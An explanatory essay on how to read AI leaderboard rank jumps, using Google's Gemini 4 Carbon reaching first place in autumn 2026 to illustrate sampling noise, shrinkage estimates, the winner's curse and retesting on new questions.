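# Regression to the mean when reading AI leaderboard rank jumps

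## Leaderboards, rank jumps and what it means for a gain to last

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their score on a test, by users' votes or by an index that combines many tests. Companies quote leaderboards when they launch a model, customers use them to choose one, and forecasters and governments look to them for signs of which laboratory is ahead. The order changes often, largely through rank jumps, in which a new model lifts its maker several places in a day. Such a jump usually reflects a better model in part, but it may also reflect a lucky draw of test questions, a choice to publish the best of several results, or training aimed at the test. The gain from these other sources tends to shrink when the model is measured again. Statisticians call the general pattern regression to the mean. After an extreme measurement, the next one is usually closer to the average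 because luck contributed to the first.

Google made a jump of this kind in the autumn of 2026. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests other companies' models, published a rebuilt version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 and its GPT-6.1 Sol had 55. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50, behind five models from those two companies. The next day Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59 according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google had moved from sixth place to first with a model that only selected users could try. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 declared Gemini back at number one in the world in the headline of its report, *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026).

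Google's Carbon led for twelve days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. That model ranked first of 74 with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on 17 November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later, Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, took third with 61 points (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Carbon was then fourth, three weeks after its launch.

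The conclusion a careful reader should have drawn on 28 October depends on what kind of table the index is and how precise its numbers are.

### Three kinds of leaderboard

The simplest kind of leaderboard gives every model the same fixed set of tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, has 500 problems from real open-source software projects. A model solves a problem if its change to the project's code passes the project's tests, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves. That score doesn't depend on which other models are on the leaderboard. But because the tasks stay the same while models improve, the best models eventually bunch up near the maximum score. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its index in September 2026 for this reason.

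Other leaderboards rank models by users' votes. The best known is Arena. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* describes it as a platform where millions of users rank models in blind comparisons. A user asks something, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. The platform turns the wins and losses into a rating, much as chess federations do. The rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, and it can drift as new votes and opponents come in, even if the model itself doesn't change.

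Combined indexes average many tests, and they can disagree about which model is ahead. Artificial Analysis gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, while the research group Epoch AI has its own Epoch Capabilities Index. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored it 61, level with OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Epoch's index the new model came first, with 166 against 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The subject mix probably explains some of this difference. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model set a record on Epoch's mathematics tests but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering, so giving coding more weight than mathematics puts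 Fable 5.1 ahead.

A model's index score can also change when the index's makers add or remove tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index on 3 September, 53 on 30 September and 57 on 27 October because the index had three new versions in under two months. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the index in February with 57 points (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), but had 30 on the version in force at the end of September. Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that a difference between scores from two versions may come from the tests as well as from the models, so only comparisons within one version are safe.

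### Score, rank and confidence interval

A model's rank depends only on how many models scored higher, not on how much higher they scored. On 28 October the top four models on the index stood at 59, 58, 57 and 55. Had Carbon scored 56 instead of 59, Google would have come third. When Fable 5.2 arrived with a lead of about five points, it took the same first place that Carbon had held with a lead of one. When scores are close together, a tiny difference moves a model several places, but a large improvement may not change its rank at all if the scores are far apart.

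Every score carries some sampling noise, which comes from the particular questions or votes that happened to turn up. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true score, meaning the average over unlimited questions of the same kind, 19 times in 20. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives intervals for a test in which models build interactive 3D scenes and human graders compare the results. On 10 November, Fable 5.2 led with a rating of 1,271 and an interval from 1,246 to 1,297. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came second with 1,204 and an interval from 1,176 to 1,232. The two intervals don't overlap, so Fable's lead was solid. Claude Opus 5.5 came third with 1,202, only two points behind Sonnet. Because these ratings are uncertain by nearly thirty points each way, a fresh set of scenes could easily have reversed second and third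 place.

The number of tasks in the Intelligence Index gives a rough idea of how noisy its scores are. One of its nine tests consists of 40 research-level physics problems and counts for a tenth of the total, according to Artificial Analysis's published methodology. Four more right answers on that test would therefore raise the index by one point, which was Carbon's entire lead over Opus 5.5. If each task in the nine tests is treated as an independent draw, the task numbers and weights imply a 95% interval of very roughly three points on either side of a model's score. Some of this noise cancels when two models are compared, because all models are given the same tasks. Even so, a one-point lead is well within the uncertainty, while the nine-point gap between Carbon and Argon is well outside it.

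So a reader on 28 October had good grounds to think that Google had made a large gain on these tests in four weeks, and that Carbon belonged in a leading group with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. There was little evidence that any one of the three was the best. Carbon's results on the individual tests were also mixed, as it led four of the nine but trailed in coding and knowledge work.

### Galton's families

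In the 1880s the English scientist Francis Galton studied the tendency of extreme results to fall back toward the average, using the heights of 928 grown children and their parents, 205 couples in all. He scaled up the women's heights to make them comparable with the men's and averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. Tall couples had tall children and short couples had short children, but on average the children's heights were only about two-thirds as far from the general average as their parents' heights.

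Galton thought the children of unusually tall or short parents tended to be closer to average height because children also inherit from remote ancestors, who were on average ordinary. His figures do not need that explanation, because the pattern also runs backwards. The parents of the tallest children were, on average, shorter than those children, and children's height cannot affect their parents' height. Nor did the population become more uniform from one generation to the next, because couples closer to average height kept having very tall or very short children, who replaced the extremes that had been lost.

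Regression to the mean occurs whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated. Suppose ten models have exactly the same ability, and a tester gives each of them forty problems. Their scores will differ somewhat, and one model will come first. On forty fresh problems, that model will on average land in the middle of the ten, because it was never better than the others. If the tests had no noise and both measured exactly the same thing, the order would be the same both times and no top score would regress. Real leaderboards lie between these two cases, and how far a top score should shrink toward the average depends on where the leaderboard lies. The next section gives the formulas.

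Regression to the mean describes averages, so a single model can go against it. Carbon's score, for example, had risen from 59 to 60 by 17 November. This was hardly a second measurement, though, because Artificial Analysis regraded every model on the physics problems that month with an improved grader. The regrading probably accounts for the extra point, and Opus 5.5 also went up by one.

### Two ways for a gain to last

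Galton compared parents with their children, but he could also have measured each parent twice. On a leaderboard, the equivalents are comparing a model with its successor and testing the same model again. These two comparisons are easy to confuse, and they need different evidence.

One way to check whether a gain lasts is to see whether the same model shows it on a later evaluation. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a score of 53 for the model, equal to GPT-6 Astra and one point above GPT-6.1 Sol, under a title that welcomed Google back among the top three labs. On the rebuilt index four weeks later, Argon was seven points behind Astra and five behind Sol. Some of the widening comes from the new scale, which spreads models further apart. For example, the gap between Sol's lowest and highest effort settings, which govern how much work a model puts into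 an answer, doubled from 10 points to 20. But a wider scale alone can't turn Argon's one-point lead over Sol into a deficit. That lead may well have been noise, and Argon may also be weaker on the tests of scientific work and mergeable code that the new index added. We can't separate these explanations from the two indexes alone. Either way, Argon did not stay level with the two GPT models on a different set of tests.

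The other question is whether the lab's next model keeps the lead. Google's February model led the index by four points over the nearest rival, but more than seven months passed before Google released another model above its lighter Flash class. That release returned Google to the top three. Carbon's successor, Neon, came only three weeks after Carbon and scored one point higher, which suggests that Google's gain in ability was not a fluke, but Neon ranked only third.

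A company choosing a model to run next month cares mostly about whether a gain is real. Someone forecasting which lab will be ahead next year cares about whether the gain will last, and a real gain can still be weak evidence of that.

### Why gains fade

Sampling noise comes from both the choice of questions and the variation in a model's answers, since the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Repeating the test reduces only the noise from varying answers. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), which checks whether hosting companies serve open models at full quality, raised the number of attempts per question from 10 to 25 on a test of reading long documents and improved the test's grading. The average 95% interval narrowed from ±4.7 points to ±2.6. But more attempts cannot show whether the chosen questions suited one model better than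 another.

The highest of several noisy scores is likely to be one that luck has pushed up, an effect economists call the winner's curse. News outlets select scores this way when they report new first places but not new fourth places. Choosing which setting's score to quote can have the same effect. On a test of questions about long PDF documents, Neon scored 33.4% at its "high" effort setting and 28.0% at the more expensive "xhigh". The extra effort may have hurt performance, or the gap may be partly chance, so anyone who quotes only the higher score may be quoting one inflated by luck. Labs have more opportunity than outsiders to pick a score raised by luck, because they can try several versions of a model before publishing anything.

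Unlike a lucky score, one inflated by tuning to the test is repeatable. A model trained on the questions, or on close copies of them, will do well on them every time, so retesting on the same tasks cannot reveal the tuning. The gain disappears only on questions the model's makers could not prepare for. In September, Artificial Analysis gave more weight to private test sets, which it said was "to prevent gaming". Since October, tests with private questions or held-out answers have made up 60% of its index. Tuning remains easier on the other 40%.

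Finally, a newer model can overtake another without any error in the older model's score. On the 3D scene test, Fable 5.2 was first on 10 November with 1,271 points. A week later it still had 1,271 points but was second, because GPT-6.2 Astra had entered at 1,318. Losing first place was no reason to lower Fable's rating, though anyone who had expected it to stay first would have been wrong. Similarly, Carbon's score held while three newer models passed it, including Google's own, the company's fourth release in seven weeks.

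## How much a gain should shrink in theory

In Galton's height data, children tended to be about two-thirds as far from the average as their parents. Leaderboard scores have an analogous fraction, which is the share of a model's distance from the average that a reader should believe. It depends on how noisy the scores are and how far apart the models really are.

### The basic rule

A measured score can be treated as the true score plus an error from sampling noise. Before the test, a reader who knows nothing specific about a new model would guess that its true score is the average of comparable models, the reference mean. After the test, the reference mean and the measured score are both imperfect estimates of the true score, so a sensible estimate is a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the measured score and 1 − w on the reference mean.

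This average misses the truth for two reasons. It takes in a fraction w of the measurement error, and it ignores a fraction 1 − w of the model's real distance from the reference mean. If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores, the average squared miss is

w² × noise variance + (1 − w)² × true variance.

Variance here means the average squared distance from the mean. The noise variance describes the errors, and the true variance describes how widely true scores spread around the reference mean. The miss is smallest when

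w = true variance / (true variance + noise variance),

and this best weight is the reliability. The rule is therefore

best estimate = reference mean + reliability × (measured score − reference mean).

Suppose comparable models have true scores with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 4 points, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The true variance is 16 and the noise variance is 4, so the reliability is 16/20, or 0.8. If a model scores 60, the best estimate of its true score is 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 58. If the error's standard deviation were 4 points, the reliability would be 0.5 and the estimate would be 55.

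Educational testers call this Kelley's formula, after the statistician Truman Kelley. Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, use it to estimate an examinee's true score as a weighted average of the examinee's own result and the average of all examinees. The weight on the examinee's own result is the reliability. Under the same assumptions, reliability is also the expected correlation between two independent, equally noisy tests of the same models, so you can measure it by retesting the models.

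Lewis (2018), a teaching article on test theory, ties a test's reliability to the population of people who take it. Likewise, a test that easily separates weak models from strong ones may be nearly useless for ordering the five best, because the true differences among those five are smaller but the noise is the same.

The rule needs a reference mean and a true variance, and outsiders rarely know either. Empirical Bayes methods estimate both from the leaderboard's scores. Lord (1969), in *Estimating True-Score Distributions in Psychological Testing*, treated test-takers' scores as a problem of this kind. The statistician Charles Stein had reached a similar rule by a different argument in the 1950s. He showed that when estimating three or more averages at once, pulling them all towards a common value can lower the expected total squared error whatever the true averages are. Baseball batting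 averages later became the standard demonstration.

### How noisy one score is

On a test that marks each task right or wrong, the standard error, or typical size of the noise in a score, is the square root of p(1 − p)/N, where p is the share of tasks the model solves and N is the number of tasks. The leaders of SWE-bench Verified scored roughly 79% on its 500 tasks in February 2026, which gives a standard error of the square root of 0.79 × 0.21 / 500, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 3.6 points either way.

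If two such models took separate sets of 500 tasks, their errors would combine to give the gap between their scores a standard error of about 2.6 points. Because real leaderboards give every model the same tasks, part of that error cancels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends using it wherever feasible. Its size depends on how strongly the two models' results correlate across tasks.

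Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the effect of that correlation across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. As a rule of thumb, on many tests the standard error of the gap between two models of similar strength is about the same as that of one model's score. For the two models at 79%, the gap's standard error is then about 1.8 points instead of 2.6. A gap still has to reach about 3.6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

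Wang found that variation in the models' answers usually adds more noise to a gap than the choice of questions does, so averaging repeated answers can reduce the noise further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score about 50% must differ by 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance threshold if the test doesn't account for both models answering the same questions. Pairing the results question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

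All of these figures assume that new questions would resemble the old ones. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with 100 different wordings of the prompt. The models were clearly distinguishable when each combination of question and wording counted as a separate observation. To estimate how the models would rank on new subjects, the paper then counted each subject as one observation. The models' intervals now overlapped, and three different models could plausibly have been fourth. A published interval may therefore be too narrow for a reader who cares about work outside the test's subjects, and a reliability computed from such an interval will be too high.

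### Why gains need a heavier discount than levels

A rank jump usually describes the difference between a new model's score and its predecessor's, and that difference is less reliable than the scores themselves.

Suppose several labs each have an old model and a new one, and the old and new scores each have a variance of 100 and a reliability of 0.95. Each set of scores then has a true variance of 95 and a noise variance of 5. Labs that did well last time mostly do well again, so we assume the correlation r between old and new measured scores is 0.9. The variance of the gains is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, or 100 + 100 − 180 = 20. Noise from the two measurements contributes 10 of that 20. Noise therefore makes up half of the variance in gains, compared with a twentieth of the variance in either set of scores.

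With equal variances and independent errors, the same steps give a general formula:

reliability of a gain = (reliability − r) / (1 − r).

If the old and new scores each have a reliability of 0.95, the gain has a reliability of 0.75 when the scores correlate at 0.8, and 0.5 when they correlate at 0.9. At a correlation of 0.95, the gains are pure noise. Subtracting the old score from the new one removes what they have in common, which is mostly real ability.

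The basic rule then applies to the gain, with the average gain as the reference mean. If labs typically gained 4 points over the period, one lab gained 12 and the reliability of gains is 0.5, the best estimate of that lab's true gain is 8. Shrinking the gain towards zero instead would wrongly assume that labs normally don't improve.

A gain should also shrink less if the old and new models took the same test, because their errors are then correlated. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors would cut the noise in the example from 10 units to 5 and raise the reliability of the gain from 0.5 to 0.75. The formula above therefore shrinks the gain too much when a lab runs both models on one fixed set of tasks, and is about right when the old and new scores come from separate sets of questions or votes.

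### The winner's curse

So far the rule assumes that a score was not chosen for being the highest. We can calculate how much that choice overstates the score.

If ten models have the same true score and independent errors that follow the same bell curve, the chance that all ten measured scores fall below some level is the chance for one model raised to the tenth power. That equals one half when the chance for one model is about 0.933, which puts the level 1.5 standard errors above the true score. The winner's score therefore has about an even chance of being more than 1.5 standard errors too high. On average, it is 1.54 standard errors too high.

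Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, worked through this problem for a business manager who picks the project with the highest estimated value. Their table, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, lists the average overstatement as 0.56 standard errors with two equal options, 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four. Each added option increases it further, but by less each time.

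The chosen option's estimate can overstate its true value on average even when the options aren't equally good. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that this average overstatement is never negative if each estimate is unbiased. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

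True differences between the options make the effect smaller, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2006 paper gave an overstatement of 0.22 for three options whose true values lie one standard error apart. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in the original simulation and raises that figure to 0.54. The overstatement is 0.21 at two standard errors apart and 0.07 at three. A leaderboard therefore has a large winner's curse when many entries are close together at the top, and almost none when there is a clear winner.

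For ten equally good models scoring about 79% on 500 tasks, an overstatement of 1.54 standard errors comes to 2.8 points. Testing the models on the same tasks reduces this, because errors that raise every score together don't help any one model win. Wang's rule of thumb implies a correlation of about 0.5 between two models' errors. If every pair of the ten had that correlation, the overstatement would fall to about 2.0 points. The models at the top of a real leaderboard also differ somewhat in quality, and *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates an overstatement of 0.9 points for the tied leaders of SWE-bench Verified. The paper also proves that among equally good models the overstatement falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many.

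The top model can still be a good choice. Gelman (2026) argues in *The optimizer's curse* that a person who picks the best-looking option may be choosing well but overestimating how good it is. When all scores are equally noisy, shrinkage pulls them together without changing the order of the models.

Shrinkage also corrects for the winner's curse, provided the reference mean and the true variance are right. If ten models are equally good, the true variance and the reliability are both zero, so the rule moves every score to the reference mean, which is their shared true score. Subtracting more from a properly shrunk score for having picked the winner would correct for the same bias twice.

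### An example from Arena

Arena, the leaderboard built on users' blind votes, lists a margin of error beside each rating. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site, gives the table for 16–22 November, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 ±10 from 4,262 votes. Its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, had 1520 ±5 from 27,193 votes. On the usual Elo scale, a seven-point lead means winning about 51 of every 100 votes between the two models.

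If the margins are 95% intervals, dividing them by 1.96 gives the standard errors, 5.1 for Carbon and 2.6 for Argon. Squaring these gives noise variances of 26 and 6.5. The ten highest ratings average 1509.1 and have a variance of 74.5. Noise accounts for an average of 11.1 of that variance across the ten models, leaving about 63.5 for true differences. Carbon's reliability is 63.5 / (63.5 + 26), or 0.71, and Argon's is 0.91.

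| Model | Rating | Margin | Reliability | Shrunk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | ±10 | 0.71 | 1521.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | ±5 | 0.91 | 1519.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 | ±9 | 0.75 | 1512.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 | ±9 | 0.75 | 1504.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | ±3 | 0.96 | 1503.2 |

Carbon shrinks to about 1522 and Argon to about 1519, so Carbon's lead falls from seven points to three. With independent errors, the unshrunk ratings imply a chance of nearly nine in ten that Carbon is truly ahead. After shrinkage, the chance is about seven in ten. The two Claude models have the same below-average rating, so both move up, and Fable 5.2 moves further because it has far fewer votes.

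These numbers depend on several assumptions. IT之家 calls the margins confidence intervals but doesn't give the level. If they are 90% intervals, Carbon's rating would shrink to about 1520 instead. The calculation also treats the errors as independent, although Arena fits all its ratings jointly from one pool of votes. And the ten models are in the table because their ratings were high, so their average probably includes some luck too.

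The true variance is the least reliable input because it is estimated from only ten numbers, and Carbon alone accounts for nearly half of their spread. If the reference mean and true variance are estimated from the other nine models, Carbon's score looks more exceptional and therefore more suspect, and its estimate falls to just under 1518, level with Argon's. The conclusion about whether Google's newer model was really ahead of its older one on Arena therefore depends on whether Carbon is included, and there is not enough data to decide that.

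Nor does the calculation cover selective submission or tuning, which the vote margins would not show.

A more basic objection to shrinkage is that it underrates exceptional models. If a model is far better than its peers, its measured scores would average out to its true score over many repeated tests, but its shrunk scores would average out too low. Shrinkage is right on average across all the models with a given measured score, but not necessarily for any particular model. Brennan (2022) makes a related argument in *Regressed Score Estimates*, that the straight-line relation between true and measured scores behind such estimates is inconsistent with some traditional assumptions of test theory. A forecaster who wants to be right overall about many rank jumps should accept the bias. Someone with separate grounds to think that one model is exceptional should adjust the reference mean to reflect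 them.

### Which average to shrink towards

The practical difficulty with the Bayesian remedy, according to Ben-Haim's lecture notes, is that someone has to supply the distribution of true values. On a leaderboard, that means deciding which models count as comparable.

Widening the group sometimes changes the estimate less than one might expect. The thirty highest-rated models on Arena averaged roughly 1496 that week, 13 points below the average of the top ten, which lowers Carbon's estimate. But their ratings were also more spread out, which raises Carbon's reliability to about 0.82 and pushes the estimate back up. With the unpublished ratings filled in by interpolation, the estimate comes out between 1521 and 1522, almost exactly where it was.

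Shrinking towards the average of a narrower group can give a different answer. Google's three best-rated models, Carbon, Argon and Neon, averaged 1520. Shrinking towards that average puts Carbon at about 1524 and raises Neon from 1513 to about 1516, whereas shrinking towards the top-ten average lowered Neon to 1512. Adding Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, rated 1490, to the group brings Neon back to about 1513. There is no obvious rule for whether Hydrogen belongs in the group.

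Very wide groups cause another problem. Xu and colleagues simulated 100 leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, each with 173 models whose true scores they knew. The winner's score was too high by 1.41 points on average. Empirical Bayes, fitted to all 173 models, removed only 0.32 points, or about 22% of the error. The likely reason is that a long tail of old and weak models makes the true variance look very large, so the reliability comes out close to 1 and the leaders' scores hardly shrink. But the leaders are bunched together, which is where noise matters most. A single bell-shaped or similar curve cannot describe both the tail and the cluster at the top.

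A method that needs no reference mean did better in the same simulation, with an error of only 0.21 points. Xu and colleagues redraw a smaller set of tasks from the real results, rank the models again and record how far the new winner's score exceeds its own score on the full set. They average this excess over thousands of redraws and scale it down to match the size of the full test. However, the method needs every model's result on every task, and its correction applies to a leaderboard position, whichever model holds it. It can also overcorrect when true gaps are about as large as the noise.

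### A moving field

Everything so far compares models at one moment. When the whole field is improving, an average of past models is out of date by the time a new model is released, and a reader who shrinks the new model's score towards that average will mistake ordinary progress for luck.

Google's jump on the Artificial Analysis index in October shows how much can depend on the choice of reference. Carbon scored 59, four weeks after Argon, which had 50 on the same version of the index. One possible reference is Google's previous score, Argon's 50. Another is Google's trend. On the September version of the index, Google rose from 30 with its February model to 53 with Argon in a little over seven months, or about 3 points a month. If we ignore the change of scale, that trend would put its next model at about 53 on the October version. A third is the field, where the three best rival models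 at the time averaged 56.7.

Carbon's standard error on the index is roughly 1.5 points. If true scores usually differ from the reference by about 3 points, the reliability is 9 / (9 + 2.25), or 0.8. The table also gives estimates for a reliability of 0.5, as on a much shorter test.

| Reference | Reference mean | Estimate at reliability 0.8 | Estimate at reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's previous model | 50 | 57.2 | 54.5 |
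| Google's own trend | 53 | 57.8 | 56.0 |
| Three best rivals | 56.7 | 58.5 | 57.8 |

If the same score is shrunk toward two different reference means, the two estimates differ by the gap between those means multiplied by 1 − reliability. On a precise test, the choice of mean moves Carbon's estimate by little more than a point, which is still more than its lead over the next model. On a noisy test, it moves the estimate by more than three points.

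The columns apply one reliability to all three references, which gives the poor ones too much weight. A lab's previous model is a poor reference in a fast-moving field because true scores will be far from its score. If they were typically 6 points away, the reliability would be 0.94 and the estimate for Carbon would be 58.5, the same as with the three rivals. A poor reference mean distorts the estimate most when a reader combines it with the reliability for a better reference.

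A forecaster can choose a reference by checking what each candidate would have predicted for earlier releases and picking the one with the smallest average squared miss. That average includes both the true variance around the reference and the noise variance, so subtracting the noise variance leaves the true variance that the basic rule needs. If Google's trend had missed its past models by an average squared error of 11.25, for example, subtracting a noise variance of 2.25 would leave 9, and the reliability would again be 0.8.

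Each candidate reference has a weakness. A lab may have released only a handful of comparable models, so one lucky score near the end can tilt its trend line. The field's average is based on more data, but using it assumes that a lab that has trailed for a year is as likely to lead as any other. Averaging only the best of rivals' scores also introduces some winner's curse. When two references predict about equally well, a weighted average of their predictions will usually be more accurate than either one, for the same reason that combining a score with a reference mean is more accurate than using either alone.

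## Retesting the same models on new questions and on other benchmarks

The shrinkage rule requires an estimate of reliability, and a good way to get one is to test the same models twice and see how much of the first result repeats. Researchers have tried this by splitting a benchmark's tasks in half, building a new test with the original's method, and comparing model rankings across benchmarks. Some of these studies find very stable rankings and others find fragile ones, mostly because they compared different sets of models.

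### Redrawing a benchmark's own tasks

Leaderboard owners rarely have a second test available. Xu and colleagues get around this by resampling the existing test tasks, the method behind their correction for the winner's curse. For SWE-bench Verified, a program draws 268 of the 500 tasks at random with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all 173 models' results on a task together because a hard task tends to be hard for every model, and the calculation has to preserve that.

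If the first-place model in a draw solves 81% of the drawn questions but 79% of the full 500, the two extra points come from luck in the draw. The program averages this excess over 5,000 draws and multiplies the average by the square root of 268/500, or 0.73, to get the correction for first place. It calculates the corrections for the other places the same way.

Drawing fewer tasks than the full 500 matters when the leaders are nearly tied. A full-size redraw starts from the observed scores, so it treats a small accidental lead as real and underestimates how much luck raised the winner's score. In smaller draws, the noise is much larger than such leads. In the simulation where the method left the winner's score 0.21 points too high, full-size redraws left it 0.46 points too high.

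The 5,000 rankings also show how secure each position is. In the snapshot Xu and colleagues took in February 2026, two entries tied for first at 79.2%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. In the middle 80% of redraws, the two leaders ranged from 1st to 6th place, and the two entries tied for ninth ranged from 5th to 21st. The paper puts neighbouring entries in the same tier as long as these ranges all have at least one place in common. The top tier contains 13 of the 173 entries, so a system that climbed from tenth place to first would still be in the same tier.

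The number 13 is soft. If the ranges cover 95% of redraws instead of 80%, the top tier grows to 24 entries, and at 99% it grows to 29. It can also shrink. The 500 problems come from only 12 software projects, and if problems from one project tend to be easy or hard together, the top tier falls to four entries. The estimate of how much luck the first-placed score contains hardly moves, going from 1.12 points to 1.16. (For the two tied leaders Xu and colleagues average the corrections for first and second place, which gives 0.9.)

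### Ranking on one half, checking on the other

Xu and colleagues tested their correction with a kind of retest. They split a benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, ranked the models on one half, and checked the top-ranked model's score on the other. They repeated this 200 times for each of 14 benchmarks. The top model's average score was lower on the second half for all 14 benchmarks, by an average of 2.38 points. Subtracting the correction, which they calculated from the first half alone, reduced the error to 0.73 points. The scores of models in second to fifth place were off by between 1.1 and 1.4 points, and the correction removed about half of that error.

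These falls are larger than a reader of the full leaderboard should expect, because scores on half a benchmark are noisier than scores on the whole. If the overstatement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, 2.38 points on the halves corresponds to about 1.7 points on the full benchmarks. Xu and colleagues' corrections to the full benchmarks average 1.3 points, so they may be slightly too small.

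The size of the effect varies a great deal between benchmarks. The table shows eight of the 14, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top model's fall on the other half | Correction to the full leaderboard | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 7.83 | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 4.35 | 3.07 | 5 |
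| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1 |
| LiveBench, coding | 128 | 81 | 1.54 | 1.11 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 1.88 | 0.87 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 1.96 | 0.90 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 2 |

The corrections are largest, and the method is least accurate, on the two tests with only 50 tasks. On the instruction-following test, the corrected score was still 3.2 points too high on average. On the airline test, the method overcorrected and left the score 1.6 points too low. A short test can still need almost no correction if it has a clear leader, as in the telecom test, where the leader scores 98% and comes first in 94% of redraws.

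A winning model's score is overstated more when its lead is small, as an example from Xu and colleagues shows. They invented two models with true scores of 50% and 50.5% and tested both on 500 tasks. The worse model won 43% of the time, and the winning score was about 1.2 points too high on average. When the better model's true score was 60%, the overstatement fell below a hundredth of a point. The method still subtracted 0.18 points, so it slightly underrates a model that is far ahead.

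Xu and colleagues also compare the correction with the pace of new records. In 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points, the amount by which the leaders in the snapshot were probably overrated. Those seven records could still reflect real improvements. Each previous leader had also come first among many entries, so its score probably contained some luck too, and part of the error cancels in the difference. A better comparison is with the noise in the gap between two leaders, which by Wang's rule of thumb is about 1.8 points on this test, more than twice the median increase. A single increase of the median size is therefore weak evidence that the new system is better than the old one, although a run of them can add up to real progress.

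Xu and colleagues describe several limits of splitting a benchmark in half. Both halves use answers the models gave on one occasion, so the method leaves out the variation from asking again, which Wang found to be a large source of noise. It also estimates how models would do on more tasks of the same kind, which may differ from a customer's own work. Leaked questions, repeated submissions and selective reporting can all inflate a score further, and splitting the tasks can't reveal them.

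### A new ImageNet

Writing new questions avoids part of that problem, and image recognition researchers did this years before language models dominated the leaderboards. By 2019 they had been competing on the same two test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for about a decade, and many had tuned their models by repeatedly checking the test score. The worry was that some of the apparent progress was only improvement on the particular images in those two sets.

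Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they went back to Flickr for photos uploaded in a similar period, hired workers on the same crowdsourcing platform to check them under the original instructions, and ended up with 10,000 new images. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the collection that had supplied the original test set. They then ran existing models, from older methods to the leaders of 2018, on the new images.

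Every model did worse when retested, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling noise can't explain that fall, because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on 10,000 images is at most one point either way.

The later, more heavily tuned models tended to lose less accuracy on the new images, whereas they should have lost the most if tuning to the old images had inflated their scores. Each extra point on the old test went with 1.11 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10. AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning boom in image recognition, trailed the 2018 leader by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet test and 28.2 on the new one. The persistence of that gain, meaning the share that reappears in a later independent test, was therefore slightly more than 100%.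 Part of the increase may come from the new test being harder, because scores further from the ceiling have more room to differ. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered the old scores almost exactly when they kept only the easiest of their candidate images.

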